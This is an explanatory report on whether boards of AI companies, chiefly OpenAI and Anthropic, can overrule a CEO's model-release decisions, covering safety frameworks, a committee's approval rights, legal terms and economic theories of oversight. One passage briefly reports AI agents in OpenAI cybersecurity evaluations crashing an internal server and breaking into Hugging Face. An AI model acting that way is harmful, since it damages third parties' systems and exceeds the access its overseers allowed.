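# Can the board of an AI company overrule a CEO who follows expert safety advice, and would outsiders know?

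## How expert safety advice becomes a company decision

A company that builds advanced AI models must decide whether and when to release each new model, and with what safeguards. At several of these companies, employees first test the model, a group of internal experts then advises on whether it is safe to release, the chief executive officer (CEO) decides, and the board of directors may reverse the CEO's decision. It is unclear whether directors could credibly use that power when the CEO and the experts agree, or how anyone outside the company would learn that they had used it.

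### The people in the chain

First, an evaluation team measures whether a model can do things that might cause serious harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. The team sends its results to an advisory group of internal experts, who recommend a safety decision to the CEO. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this group the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and chooses its members from the leaders of different parts of the company.

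The CEO heads management, the full-time executives who run the company from day to day, including hiring, spending and launch dates. The board appoints and can dismiss the CEO, approves the largest commitments and oversees management, but it does not ordinarily run the business, and most directors have a main occupation elsewhere. A large company's board commonly holds four to ten regular meetings a year, with committee meetings and urgent calls in between, so a release decision can easily come up between regular meetings.

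Because staff and executives spend more hours on a model than directors do, they know far more about it, a gap that economists call information asymmetry. The gap tends to be widest for independent directors, board members who have no job at the company and no material tie to it or its CEO. Their distance frees them to disagree, but it also keeps them out of daily conversations about the model. This gap can separate formal authority, the right to decide under the company's rules or the law, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision and usually lies with whoever has the information. A board may hold formal authority over a release while the CEO and the advisory group hold real authority.

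A company's legal form affects whose interests its directors must serve. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of outside trustees that can elect directors. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board oversees safety and security across OpenAI.

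An override is a board decision that reverses or changes one of the CEO's decisions. In an override to stop, the board blocks or delays something the CEO approved. In an override to proceed, the board orders the company to go ahead with something the CEO held back.

### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, a month after its board dismissed and then reinstated its CEO, Sam Altman. The framework is a company policy for catastrophic risks in four areas: cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. Staff were to score each model in each area as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI committed to release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and to develop a model further only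 if that score was high or below.

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested the models and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. If the report contained a case for action, such as raising a model's risk score, the SAG weighed the evidence. The SAG's chair then forwarded the case to leadership, with a draft of the next steps and the reasons for them, and sent the board a copy. Leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designated, made the decision and ensured that staff put the safeguards in place. The board could review the decision and demand more information. Where necessary, it could "reverse a decision" or mandate a different course. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to fast-track the process.

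The CEO made every decision in this process by default, and also chose the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board. Membership was to rotate every year, but the CEO could reappoint people. The CEO also did not have to wait for the group's advice. OpenAI added, "for the avoidance of doubt", that leadership could decide without the SAG and that the SAG could not "filibuster".

OpenAI's instructions also tilted the SAG's advice toward milder measures. The group was asked to recommend measures that were as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort. A recommendation to hold a model back would therefore be a strong signal, while a director could learn less from a recommendation to release. The chair also made any final decision the group needed, so a divided SAG could still submit a single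 view.

Some press coverage described the board's power as a veto. SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) reported that directors would gain "veto power" over Altman if they judged the risks too high, although its headline gave the blocking power to the safety team, which could only report and recommend. KION's *OpenAI says board has final say on safety of new AI models* was closer to OpenAI's text in describing a right to reverse leadership's decisions. A requirement for the board's advance consent would have stopped a launch until the directors voted. Under OpenAI's process, the CEO's decision stood unless the directors acted, and OpenAI set no waiting period between the decision and the launch, no deadline for a review and no test of when a reversal was "necessary". The result would therefore be the same whether the directors had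 studied the documents and agreed or had never opened them.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that an explicit right to override gives a board options other than firing the CEO. A director who objects to one launch can contest it without trying to remove the CEO, which ought to make objections easier to raise. Whether it would in practice depends on how the CEO, staff and investors would respond.

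### Two scenarios in which the board stays silent

OpenAI's 2023 framework ends with two invented examples of this process. In one, the Preparedness team's monthly report raises a newly trained model's persuasion score, measured before safeguards, to "high". The SAG's chair accepts the evidence, so OpenAI must not deploy the model until safeguards bring the score down to medium, and must secure it against theft, probably by foreign disinformation groups. The team proposes safeguards, the SAG agrees with them, and the chair sends the plan to leadership for a final decision while the board receives all the documents. Leadership accepts the plan, and the board does not overrule the decision. Later tests, and an outside audit if OpenAI can find qualified auditors, confirm that the safeguards have brought the score down to medium, and OpenAI may then deploy the model.

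In the other example, the Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting models, and its revised estimates put cybersecurity risk at "critical" within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team asks for the fast track. The SAG and the CEO agree with the evidence, so OpenAI must stop training and developing that model until there are safeguards that would bring the score down to "high". The SAG works out the safeguards, the CEO approves them, and the board again does not overrule the decision.

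These are only illustrations, but in both of them the experts advise caution and the CEO takes the advice, so a board could have reversed the main decision only by ordering the company to proceed. Neither example shows what people usually have in mind when they call a board a safety check, which is directors halting a launch that the CEO wants. That could have happened at the end of the persuasion example, when someone clears the model for deployment, but the board has no part in the story at that point.

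### What the version of April 2025 changed

OpenAI replaced the beta in April 2025. By then it had a specialised committee, the SSC, for the board's part of the work. OpenAI had formed the SSC in May 2024 and announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. OpenAI (2025) later described the committee as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

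Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) uses it to judge whether the model has crossed one of two thresholds. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" capability if it opens a qualitatively new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a model crosses either threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. The SAG may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release.

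Under Appendix B of the same document, the CEO or the CEO's designate makes all final decisions, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. The CEO still appoints the SAG and may still act without it. The SSC has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports. The sentence on reversing decisions is almost unchanged, and it gives that power to the full board, not the SSC.

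OpenAI has dropped most of what surrounded that sentence in 2023, including the commitment to consult the board on appointments to the SAG, the monthly report to directors, the promise that directors would receive documentation without having to ask for it, and the example scenarios. On paper, directors kept the right to reverse a decision but lost several of the arrangements that would have helped them judge when to consider it. The committee may in practice see everything it saw before, or more, since a published policy need not list every paper that goes to a board. But under the new text, a director who complains of not having seen a document can no longer point to a written commitment to provide it.

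The test for release also changed. In 2023 a model needed a score of medium or below. Since 2025 the SAG has had to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, taking into account what comparable models from other companies already make possible. OpenAI's reason for the change was that repeating capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to check whether the safeguards worked, which may well be right. The scores also involved judgement, but the new test is harder for a part-time director to dispute, because disagreeing about sufficiency requires engaging with the same evidence the experts have just assessed.

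OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. No such update seems to have appeared in time. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union but refers readers back to Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. On August 18, with signs that a coming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would "evolve". Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite under way in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

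Two weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), in which it placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The September 1 post still linked the framework's name to the announcement of the April 2025 version. No later version has surfaced, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) still lists the SAG as reviewer and the SSC as overseer. Appendix B therefore remains the fullest public account of who decides. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but the appendices detail safeguards only for the High level. OpenAI described Astra's protections in its posts, but the framework contained no Critical standard that a director could use to test the company's judgement.

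### When the board has experts on its side, and when it has none

How hard it is to override the CEO depends on what the experts advise. If the experts advise either releasing a model or holding it back, and the CEO decides to do one or the other, there are four cases.

| | CEO decides to release | CEO decides to hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts advise release** | Hard case: an override to stop contradicts both | An override to proceed sides with the experts against the CEO |
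| **Experts advise holding** | Easier case: an override to stop sides with the experts against the CEO | Hard case: an override to proceed contradicts both |

The easier case is when the experts advise holding a model and the CEO releases it anyway. Directors who step in do not need to understand the model better than the CEO. They can adopt the SAG's reasons and, if challenged later, cite a written recommendation from the company's own specialists. Directors have similar support for overruling a CEO who is more cautious than the experts, although they may well hesitate to press for a launch that the CEO would have to carry out and does not want.

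When the CEO and the experts agree, a board that overrules them needs its own reasons. Directors who stop a release that both favour must believe that the experts have missed or underestimated a danger. Directors who order a release that both oppose must believe that the experts have exaggerated a danger, and must accept responsibility for the consequences if the board is wrong. OpenAI's two scenarios of 2023 both belong in this last cell of the table.

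Real decisions don't always fit the four cells. The SAG may recommend a release on conditions, and the CEO may approve the release but loosen a condition, so that they agree about the launch but disagree about what makes it safe. Restoring the condition would be easier for the board than opposing the experts, but it would need to know that the SAG had asked for the condition. The CEO may also decide without any advice from the SAG, which leaves directors no recommendation to adopt or contradict. Even when the SAG's recommendation matches the CEO's wishes, the two may not have assessed the evidence independently, because the CEO appoints the SAG and can decline to reappoint its members, and the chair can settle a split.

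## The legal power of each board to reverse the CEO

### The default rule in Delaware

Most boards could overrule a CEO's decision about a launch without a safety framework or special clause giving them that authority. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Section 141(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law puts a corporation's business and affairs under the management or direction of its board, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise. The CEO acts on authority that the board delegates and can ordinarily take back. The directors can therefore vote to stop a launch that the CEO has approved, or to launch a model that the CEO has held back.

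The board's power to reverse the CEO has practical limits. Directors act as a body, so by default they decide either by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum or by written consent signed by every director. A single worried director can ask for documents and press for a vote but cannot stop a launch alone. A vote also does little about what the company has already done. It does not free the company from contracts the CEO has signed with customers, and it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the company has published for anyone to copy. Even a board with complete authority over a release may therefore have only a few days to use it effectively.

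### What a written safety power adds

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the board no power over the CEO's decisions that directors of an ordinary Delaware company don't already have. This kind of clause permits a board to act but does not require it to, so a board that leaves the CEO's decision alone does not breach it.

A written power can still change who decides, and what happens if nobody does. A company can authorise a small committee to act without first getting the full board's agreement. It can require the directors' consent before a launch, so that the model is delayed if they do nothing. It can limit what directors may consider, or promise a public authority that it will keep the arrangement, so that the authority can object if the company drops it. Where a parent organisation controls a company through shares, a contract can give the parent's directors a say over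 individual decisions that section 141(a) otherwise leaves to the subsidiary's board. OpenAI has used all of these devices since 2024, mostly in documents other than its framework.

### OpenAI's committee before the restructuring

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory committee that included the CEO, Sam Altman. Altman had announced it only weeks after dismantling an earlier safety group, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (Morris, 2024). Its first job was to review OpenAI's safety and security practices over 90 days. It could make recommendations to the full board but could not override the CEO.

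Altman left the SSC in September 2024, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee. Its four members were Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Morris said the committee had gone from making recommendations to being able to delay launches. OpenAI said, more loosely, that the SSC would exercise its oversight of launches, including the authority to delay them, "along with the full board". This left it unclear whether the four directors could delay a launch that the rest of the board wanted.

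The answer may be in a unanimous written consent that the board signed on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement. The consent sets out the SSC's authority, but OpenAI has not published it. OpenAI also promised in the announcement that the SSC would approve a new, unified safety framework with success criteria for launches, which would give the committee influence over the rules as well as over individual releases.

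The restructuring of October 2025 changed the SSC's legal position. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit business became OpenAI Group PBC, which the Foundation controls. OpenAI Group has its own board, and section 141(a) gives that board the authority to manage it. The SSC remained a committee of the Foundation, so it was now overseeing another corporation's launches and could no longer rely on the default rule.

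As a shareholder, the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of shares, and it can remove them. Certain changes, such as amending the company's mission or selling its main assets, also need its approval, but a model release does not. Replacing a board to stop one launch would be slow and drastic, so the SSC needed its own power to stop a launch.

### The terms that the attorneys general secured

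The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and OpenAI needed both not to object to its restructuring. It agreed to conditions in an October 27 memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The next day, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar terms in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

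Under both sets of terms, the SSC can require measures to reduce risk, up to and including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would otherwise permit the release. This matters most when the experts and the CEO agree. If the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds that a model's safeguards are sufficient and the CEO approves the launch, the SSC can still stop it without showing that either of them misapplied the framework. OpenAI also described this in California as a power that the SSC already had, and attributed it to the committee without mentioning the full board, which partly answers the question left open in 2024.

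The memorandum with the California Attorney General goes further than a power to halt. It requires OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. If this works like a normal approval right, the company can't launch a model until the committee agrees. Inattention by the directors would therefore hold up a release, whereas under Appendix B it would let the release go ahead.

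Lawyers who had opposed the restructuring thought the Foundation's approval rights were a real gain. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) listed them among the reasons the outcome was a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. But outsiders cannot check how far these rights extend, because the contract is not public. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was complaining that OpenAI had not disclosed the contract's wording, said whether it remained in place, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision.

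The definition of a safety decision determines which decisions reach the committee. Releasing a powerful new model surely counts, but it is less obvious whether a training run or a military contract does. In July 2026 OpenAI patched an internal server that its AI agents had crashed, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days after the crash. Within a week, agents in those evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Although resuming the evaluations involved no launch, it was a decision about the safety of model development, so it falls within the SSC's oversight on any ordinary reading. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in it. If management decides what counts as a safety decision, the committee may have a strong right over only a narrow range of decisions.

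It is also unclear whether the SSC can order a delay or only request one. OpenAI used the word "require" in the memorandum, but Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He used the same verb when he testified in May 2026 in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions before "final review" had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

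Directors often phrase instructions as requests, and the mention of a final review suggests that launches do wait for the committee. Still, if management complied both times, the committee has not yet had to turn a request into an order. The testimony does weaken an argument in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), where a critic named Weissman called the Foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal requests are some evidence, but Kolter's account does not establish whether the CEO had already decided to release those models, so it is unclear whether either delay was strictly an override.

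#### Reasons that directors may not consider

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance several interests, but OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation exempts safety and security questions from this requirement. On those questions, directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule covers decisions of the Safety and Security Committee. It relies on section 141(a), which lets a company vary the default rule in its certificate.

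The rule protects directors who override the CEO to stop a launch. A shareholder who loses money as a result would struggle to argue that the directors had neglected returns, since the certificate forbade them to consider returns. The rule also removes the most obvious argument for overriding the CEO to proceed with a launch, that delay is costing the company revenue. But a director could still argue from the mission that holding back a model keeps a defensive security tool from hospitals, or leaves the lead to a less careful developer. A director with commercial motives could make the same arguments, and a court would have difficulty distinguishing that director from one motivated by the mission.

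#### The chair's seat in the room

The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and may not sit on OpenAI Group's. In exchange, Kolter, the chair, has the right to observe all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and its committees. He receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get about safety and security. He can listen and argue but not vote, so his legal power over a launch comes entirely from the SSC.

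OpenAI also promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named anyone. The Foundation has since announced that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, will join its board and the SSC. He will be only a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group, so he appears to fill the promised seat.

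#### Who could enforce the terms

The attorneys general have the clearest legal route. California's attorney general and OpenAI agreed in the memorandum to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI must give California advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, and must promptly hand over the contract that contains the approval right. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, that state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of non-profits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. OpenAI must give her advance notice of significant governance changes.

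These rights do more to preserve the SSC's power than to ensure that the SSC uses it. If OpenAI abolished the committee or cancelled its approval right, California could go to court over a broken promise. But if the SSC reviewed a dangerous model and approved it, OpenAI would have kept that promise, and an attorney general would have to make the harder argument that the directors had breached the duties of loyalty and care they owe to the Foundation and its mission.

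Employees and users are not parties to the memorandum. The Foundation could presumably sue OpenAI Group for breaking the contract between them, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be suing a company they help run.

### Whether any text lets the board order a release

The terms the attorneys general negotiated let the SSC block a launch but not order one. Even after the committee approves a model, OpenAI Group remains free to wait. An order to proceed would have to come from OpenAI Group's own board, using its ordinary authority over the CEO.

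Appendix B is broader, because a right to "mandate a revised course of action" could cover an order to launch as well as an order to stop. But OpenAI wrote that sentence in April 2025, before it had separate boards for the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and has not revised it, so "the Board" might now mean either one. The ambiguity is less important because the two boards have almost the same members.

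| Basis of the power at OpenAI | Who holds it | Override to stop | Override to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's section 141(a) | OpenAI Group's board | Yes | Yes |
| Preparedness Framework, Appendix B | "The Board", now ambiguous | Yes | Yes, on a natural reading |
| Power to require mitigations | SSC | Yes | No |
| Contractual approval right | SSC | Yes, by withholding approval | No |

Holding a model back is therefore legally easier than releasing it. If the CEO approves a launch, either OpenAI Group's board or the SSC can stop it. If the CEO holds a model and OpenAI Group's board orders its release, the SSC can still refuse, because its approval right covers the company's actions no matter who initiates them. The board would then need the SSC's agreement, or would have to wait until the Foundation's board changed the SSC's members or authority. California would be entitled to advance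 notice of any material change to that authority.

### How twelve companies describe their boards' role

Few other companies have put anything comparable in writing. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, compared the published safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., first published December 2025). They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

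Each mark is one of seven values: 0% if the company's framework omits the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail and 100% for an exemplary treatment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher gave the first marks for governance, and two others checked all the marks for consistency.

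On one criterion, oversight by a risk committee of the board, Stelling and colleagues counted three companies. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% and Anthropic 25%, while the other nine scored 10% or below. Even three is generous, since the researchers note that Anthropic's framework has no designated risk committee. Other marks in the study show how little the board's role has to do with the rest of a company's process:

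| Company | Protocol for release decisions | Board risk committee | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 90% | 35% |
| Naver | 50% or more | 90% | 18% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% or below | 16% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% or below | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% or more | 10% or below | 12% |

Under Naver's framework, unlike OpenAI's, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision itself. There is therefore no CEO's decision to override, and a launch cannot go ahead if the directors stay silent. This is the strongest formal role for directors in the study. Yet Naver scored only 10% for reporting risks to senior management and the board, so its framework gives directors little assurance of hearing what they would need to know to make that decision.

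OpenAI's 90% score is based on the passage of Appendix B that gives the SSC visibility and lets the board reverse decisions. The passage consists mostly of things directors "can" and "may" do, so the score looks high given how the researchers treat such words elsewhere. They acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present and cannot judge how well it works. Because they read only the frameworks, they gave OpenAI no credit for the stronger terms it had agreed with the attorneys general.

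A board's power comes from corporate law, so a low mark means only that the company has published little about its board. The directors of the nine low-scoring companies have no public commitment that they or anyone else could hold the CEO to. Such commitments have begun to have legal consequences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company might be in violation if it failed to send directors a report that its framework promises them, but almost certainly not if its board failed to reverse the CEO.

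### Anthropic

Anthropic is a single corporation with one board, so the default rule applies more simply than at OpenAI. Its directors can reverse the CEO, Dario Amodei, in either direction by majority vote. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, adds rules about who prepares a decision and who is told about it.

Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Under it, staff send a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models. The two executives decide, then share the decision with the board and the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The board also receives both reports and approves changes to the policy. The LTBT receives the deployment decision, the Safeguards Report and any feedback on it before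 Anthropic goes ahead with the deployment.

OpenAI's directors have an express right to reverse a decision but must ask for documents, whereas Anthropic's receive the documents but have no such express right. Anthropic's directors may be better placed to override the CEO, because the law already gives them the power to reverse a decision but does not give them a routine report on each model. However, neither the board nor the trustees have to approve a launch under this version, so here too the executives' decision stands if the directors do nothing.

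The division of roles described above comes from version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. Version 3 removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make a model safe enough. A new version can move tasks from one executive to another, but it cannot take away the board's authority under section 141(a), which only the statute or the certificate of incorporation can limit.

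Dropping the pause commitment weakened directors' arguments more than their power. Under the old policy, a director who wanted to stop a launch could argue that the company had publicly committed to wait. Now the director has to persuade colleagues that waiting is right even if competitors carry on. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, and found no comparable explanation when xAI weakened its own framework.

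### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and the directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have ultimate authority over its launches. Model releases are a small part of what they oversee, alongside a search engine, an advertising business and much else. Google DeepMind refers in its framework to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates, but does not name them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee, and the text does not show whether any director sees a release decision before it takes effect.

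Meta has a clearer process but leaves it to management. Its framework sets out criteria for release decisions, refers to a specific leadership team and commits the company to stop development if its safeguards fail. Stelling and colleagues gave the framework 75% for its decision protocol and almost nothing for the board's role in it.

xAI's framework has neither a detailed protocol nor a formal route for reporting risks upwards, and scored 0% on the second point. The company revised it in August 2025 and in several places replaced "would" with "may". Even its most drastic measure, shutting down a system, is something that xAI "may" do if it judges the risk to be material and unjustifiable.

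All three boards nonetheless already have the legal power to overrule a CEO. The corporate laws of Nevada and Texas, the states that technology companies most often consider as alternatives to Delaware, also put the board in charge of the business, so this power does not depend on where a company is registered. Directors might not dare to use it, particularly at companies whose founders hold most of the votes.

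### The board committees promised in the White House accord

The gap the study found may narrow. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to operate internal controls on their models, have an internal team verify that the controls work, and bring in an external auditor or evaluator. Each company also agreed to designate an independent board committee to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

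Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia were among the nine companies that scored 10% or below for a board risk committee. If these four create the committees they promised, the number of companies in the study with one will rise from two or three to at least six, or seven if Anthropic creates one too. Amazon and Microsoft, which also scored 10% or below, did not sign.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. At a later meeting, the companies agreed with the White House to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, 2027.

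The signatories promised a committee that receives reports and sees that problems are fixed. This committee might insist on a delay while engineers repair a faulty control, but the signatories did not promise it any authority over releases. Each board could grant that authority by passing a resolution that lets the committee halt a launch, much as OpenAI's board set out the powers of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024.

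## When it makes sense for a board to overrule a better-informed CEO

Directors who can legally overrule a CEO may still have good reasons not to. They know less about an AI model than the CEO and the experts do, so they could replace a good decision with a bad one. Economists have studied this problem in general terms since at least the 1970s. In their theories, a "principal" has the right to decide and a better-informed "agent" proposes what to do. In a decision about releasing a model, the board is the principal and the CEO, advised by the experts, is the agent.

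### Why an uninformed board approves

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which gives a board and its management as one example. In the paper's theory, management looks for a project to propose. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one would be disastrous. Management and the board can each try to find out what the projects are worth, and either may fail.

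| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B | The board's gain from the project it would like best |
| b | Management's private benefit from its own favourite, such as prestige or an easier job |
| α | The share of B that the board can expect if management's favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
| β | The share of b that management can expect if the board's favourite goes ahead (above 0, at most 1) |
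| E, e | The probability that the board (E) or management (e) learns what the projects are worth |
| gP(E), gA(e) | The cost to the board and to management of the effort this takes |

If the board has the right to decide, the two sides can expect these payoffs:

Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Management: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

With probability E, the board knows the projects' values and chooses its own favourite, whatever management has proposed, which gives the first term in each line. With probability 1 − E, the board doesn't know the values. If management does, it proposes its own favourite and the board approves, which gives the second term. The board approves because management's favourite is worth something to the board (α is above zero), whereas a project picked blindly might be the disastrous one.

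If the board never learns anything, E is zero, its effort costs nothing, and its payoff simplifies to eαB. If the board had given management an irrevocable right to decide, its payoff would be eαB + (1 − e)EB − gP(E), which also simplifies to eαB when E is zero. The right to overrule is therefore worth nothing to a board that stays uninformed. Management gets its way in both cases, so it has real authority even when the board keeps formal authority.

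Aghion and Tirole mention one exception in a footnote, and it matters a great deal for AI safety. The argument for approving blindly assumes that management would never propose anything that leaves the board worse off than doing nothing. If management might propose a harmful project, a board that knows little about the AI model may have good reason to withhold approval until management produces evidence that rules the harm out, even if the board has no specific reason to reject the project. The board must be able to verify that evidence, for example through test records that an outside specialist could check.

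In the theory, a board that learns the projects' values gains (1 − αe)B compared with relying on management. Here e is the probability that management is informed, B is the board's benefit from its own preferred project, and α is the share of B it gets from management's favourite. If e and α are both 90%, the gain is only 19% of B. If α falls to 50%, the gain rises to 55%. A board that trusts a competent CEO therefore has little reason to study the CEO's decisions, and will be poorly prepared on the rare occasion when the CEO is wrong.

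Aghion and Tirole add that boards investigate less when a decision is urgent, because each week of study uses up part of the product's useful life. Directors who wait for the final documents before getting involved usually have to approve whatever is in them. Management can exploit this by proposing a doubtful project late. Sharing the work among several directors can make this worse, since a director who studies a decision does all the work of that study but gets only part of the benefit, and so may leave the reading to the others.

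### What close supervision costs

In Aghion and Tirole's theory, directors who find out as much as they can discourage management from doing its own research. Management gains (1 − E)b by learning the projects' values, so it gains less when the board is more likely to know them already. This applies even to managers who fully share the board's aims, because their work makes no difference when the board would have made the same choice without it.

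Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Let B be 100 and α be 80%, and suppose that management is informed 90% of the time if the board never investigates. The board's payoff is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or 72. If the board became informed 30% of the time and management worked as hard as before, the board's payoff would rise to about 80. But if management's success rate falls in proportion to the board's scrutiny, from 90% to 63%, the payoff drops to about 65, even before counting the board's own effort. On these figures, occasional supervision by part-time directors is worse than none. The board's payoff exceeds 72 only with much more scrutiny. If it is informed 80% of the time, for example, its payoff is about 83.

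Whether this applies to safety testing depends on the task. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case from ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement. In ordinary monitoring, closer checking only improves behaviour. Checking that staff ran every required test is monitoring of this kind, so directors can do it without discouraging anyone. Looking for a danger that nobody has thought of takes initiative, and staff might show less of it if they expect directors to redo their work. Safety researchers probably care about the result for its own sake, which would weaken the effect.

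A board can limit the damage by being selective. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior with many subordinates can build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, so that they keep their initiative on everything else. They also describe an arrangement in which management may start a project without permission and the board can stop it later at some loss. The board then intervenes only when the project would do enough damage to justify that loss. This is close to Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, under which the CEO's decision stands unless the board reverses it. The arrangement suits ordinary business decisions better than the release of a dangerous model, because some of the harm may be irreversible by the time the board acts.

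Close supervision can also discourage a CEO from sharing information with the board. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that directors both advise a CEO and monitor him. A CEO who shares what he knows gets better advice, but he also gives the board information it can use to overrule him. In a working paper of the same name, Adams and Ferreira (2005) set this out as a sequence. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be. The CEO learns something about the company's options and decides whether to tell the board, which then gathers its own information and decides how closely to monitor him. If monitoring succeeds, the board imposes the project it prefers. Otherwise, the CEO chooses with the board's advice.

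In this theory, CEOs dislike being overruled, partly because they lose their staff's respect. They therefore tell a very independent board less, so shareholders may do better with a friendlier board that monitors the CEO less but is better informed. This complicates any attempt to make a safety override credible by appointing tougher directors, who may be more willing to overrule the CEO but know less.

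The result depends on the CEO's control over what the board hears. Adams and Ferreira assume that directors cannot punish a CEO for withholding information, because they spend too little time at the company to know what to ask for. A rule that sends the experts' reports straight to directors would reduce the CEO's control, though the rule alone does not determine how information actually reaches them.

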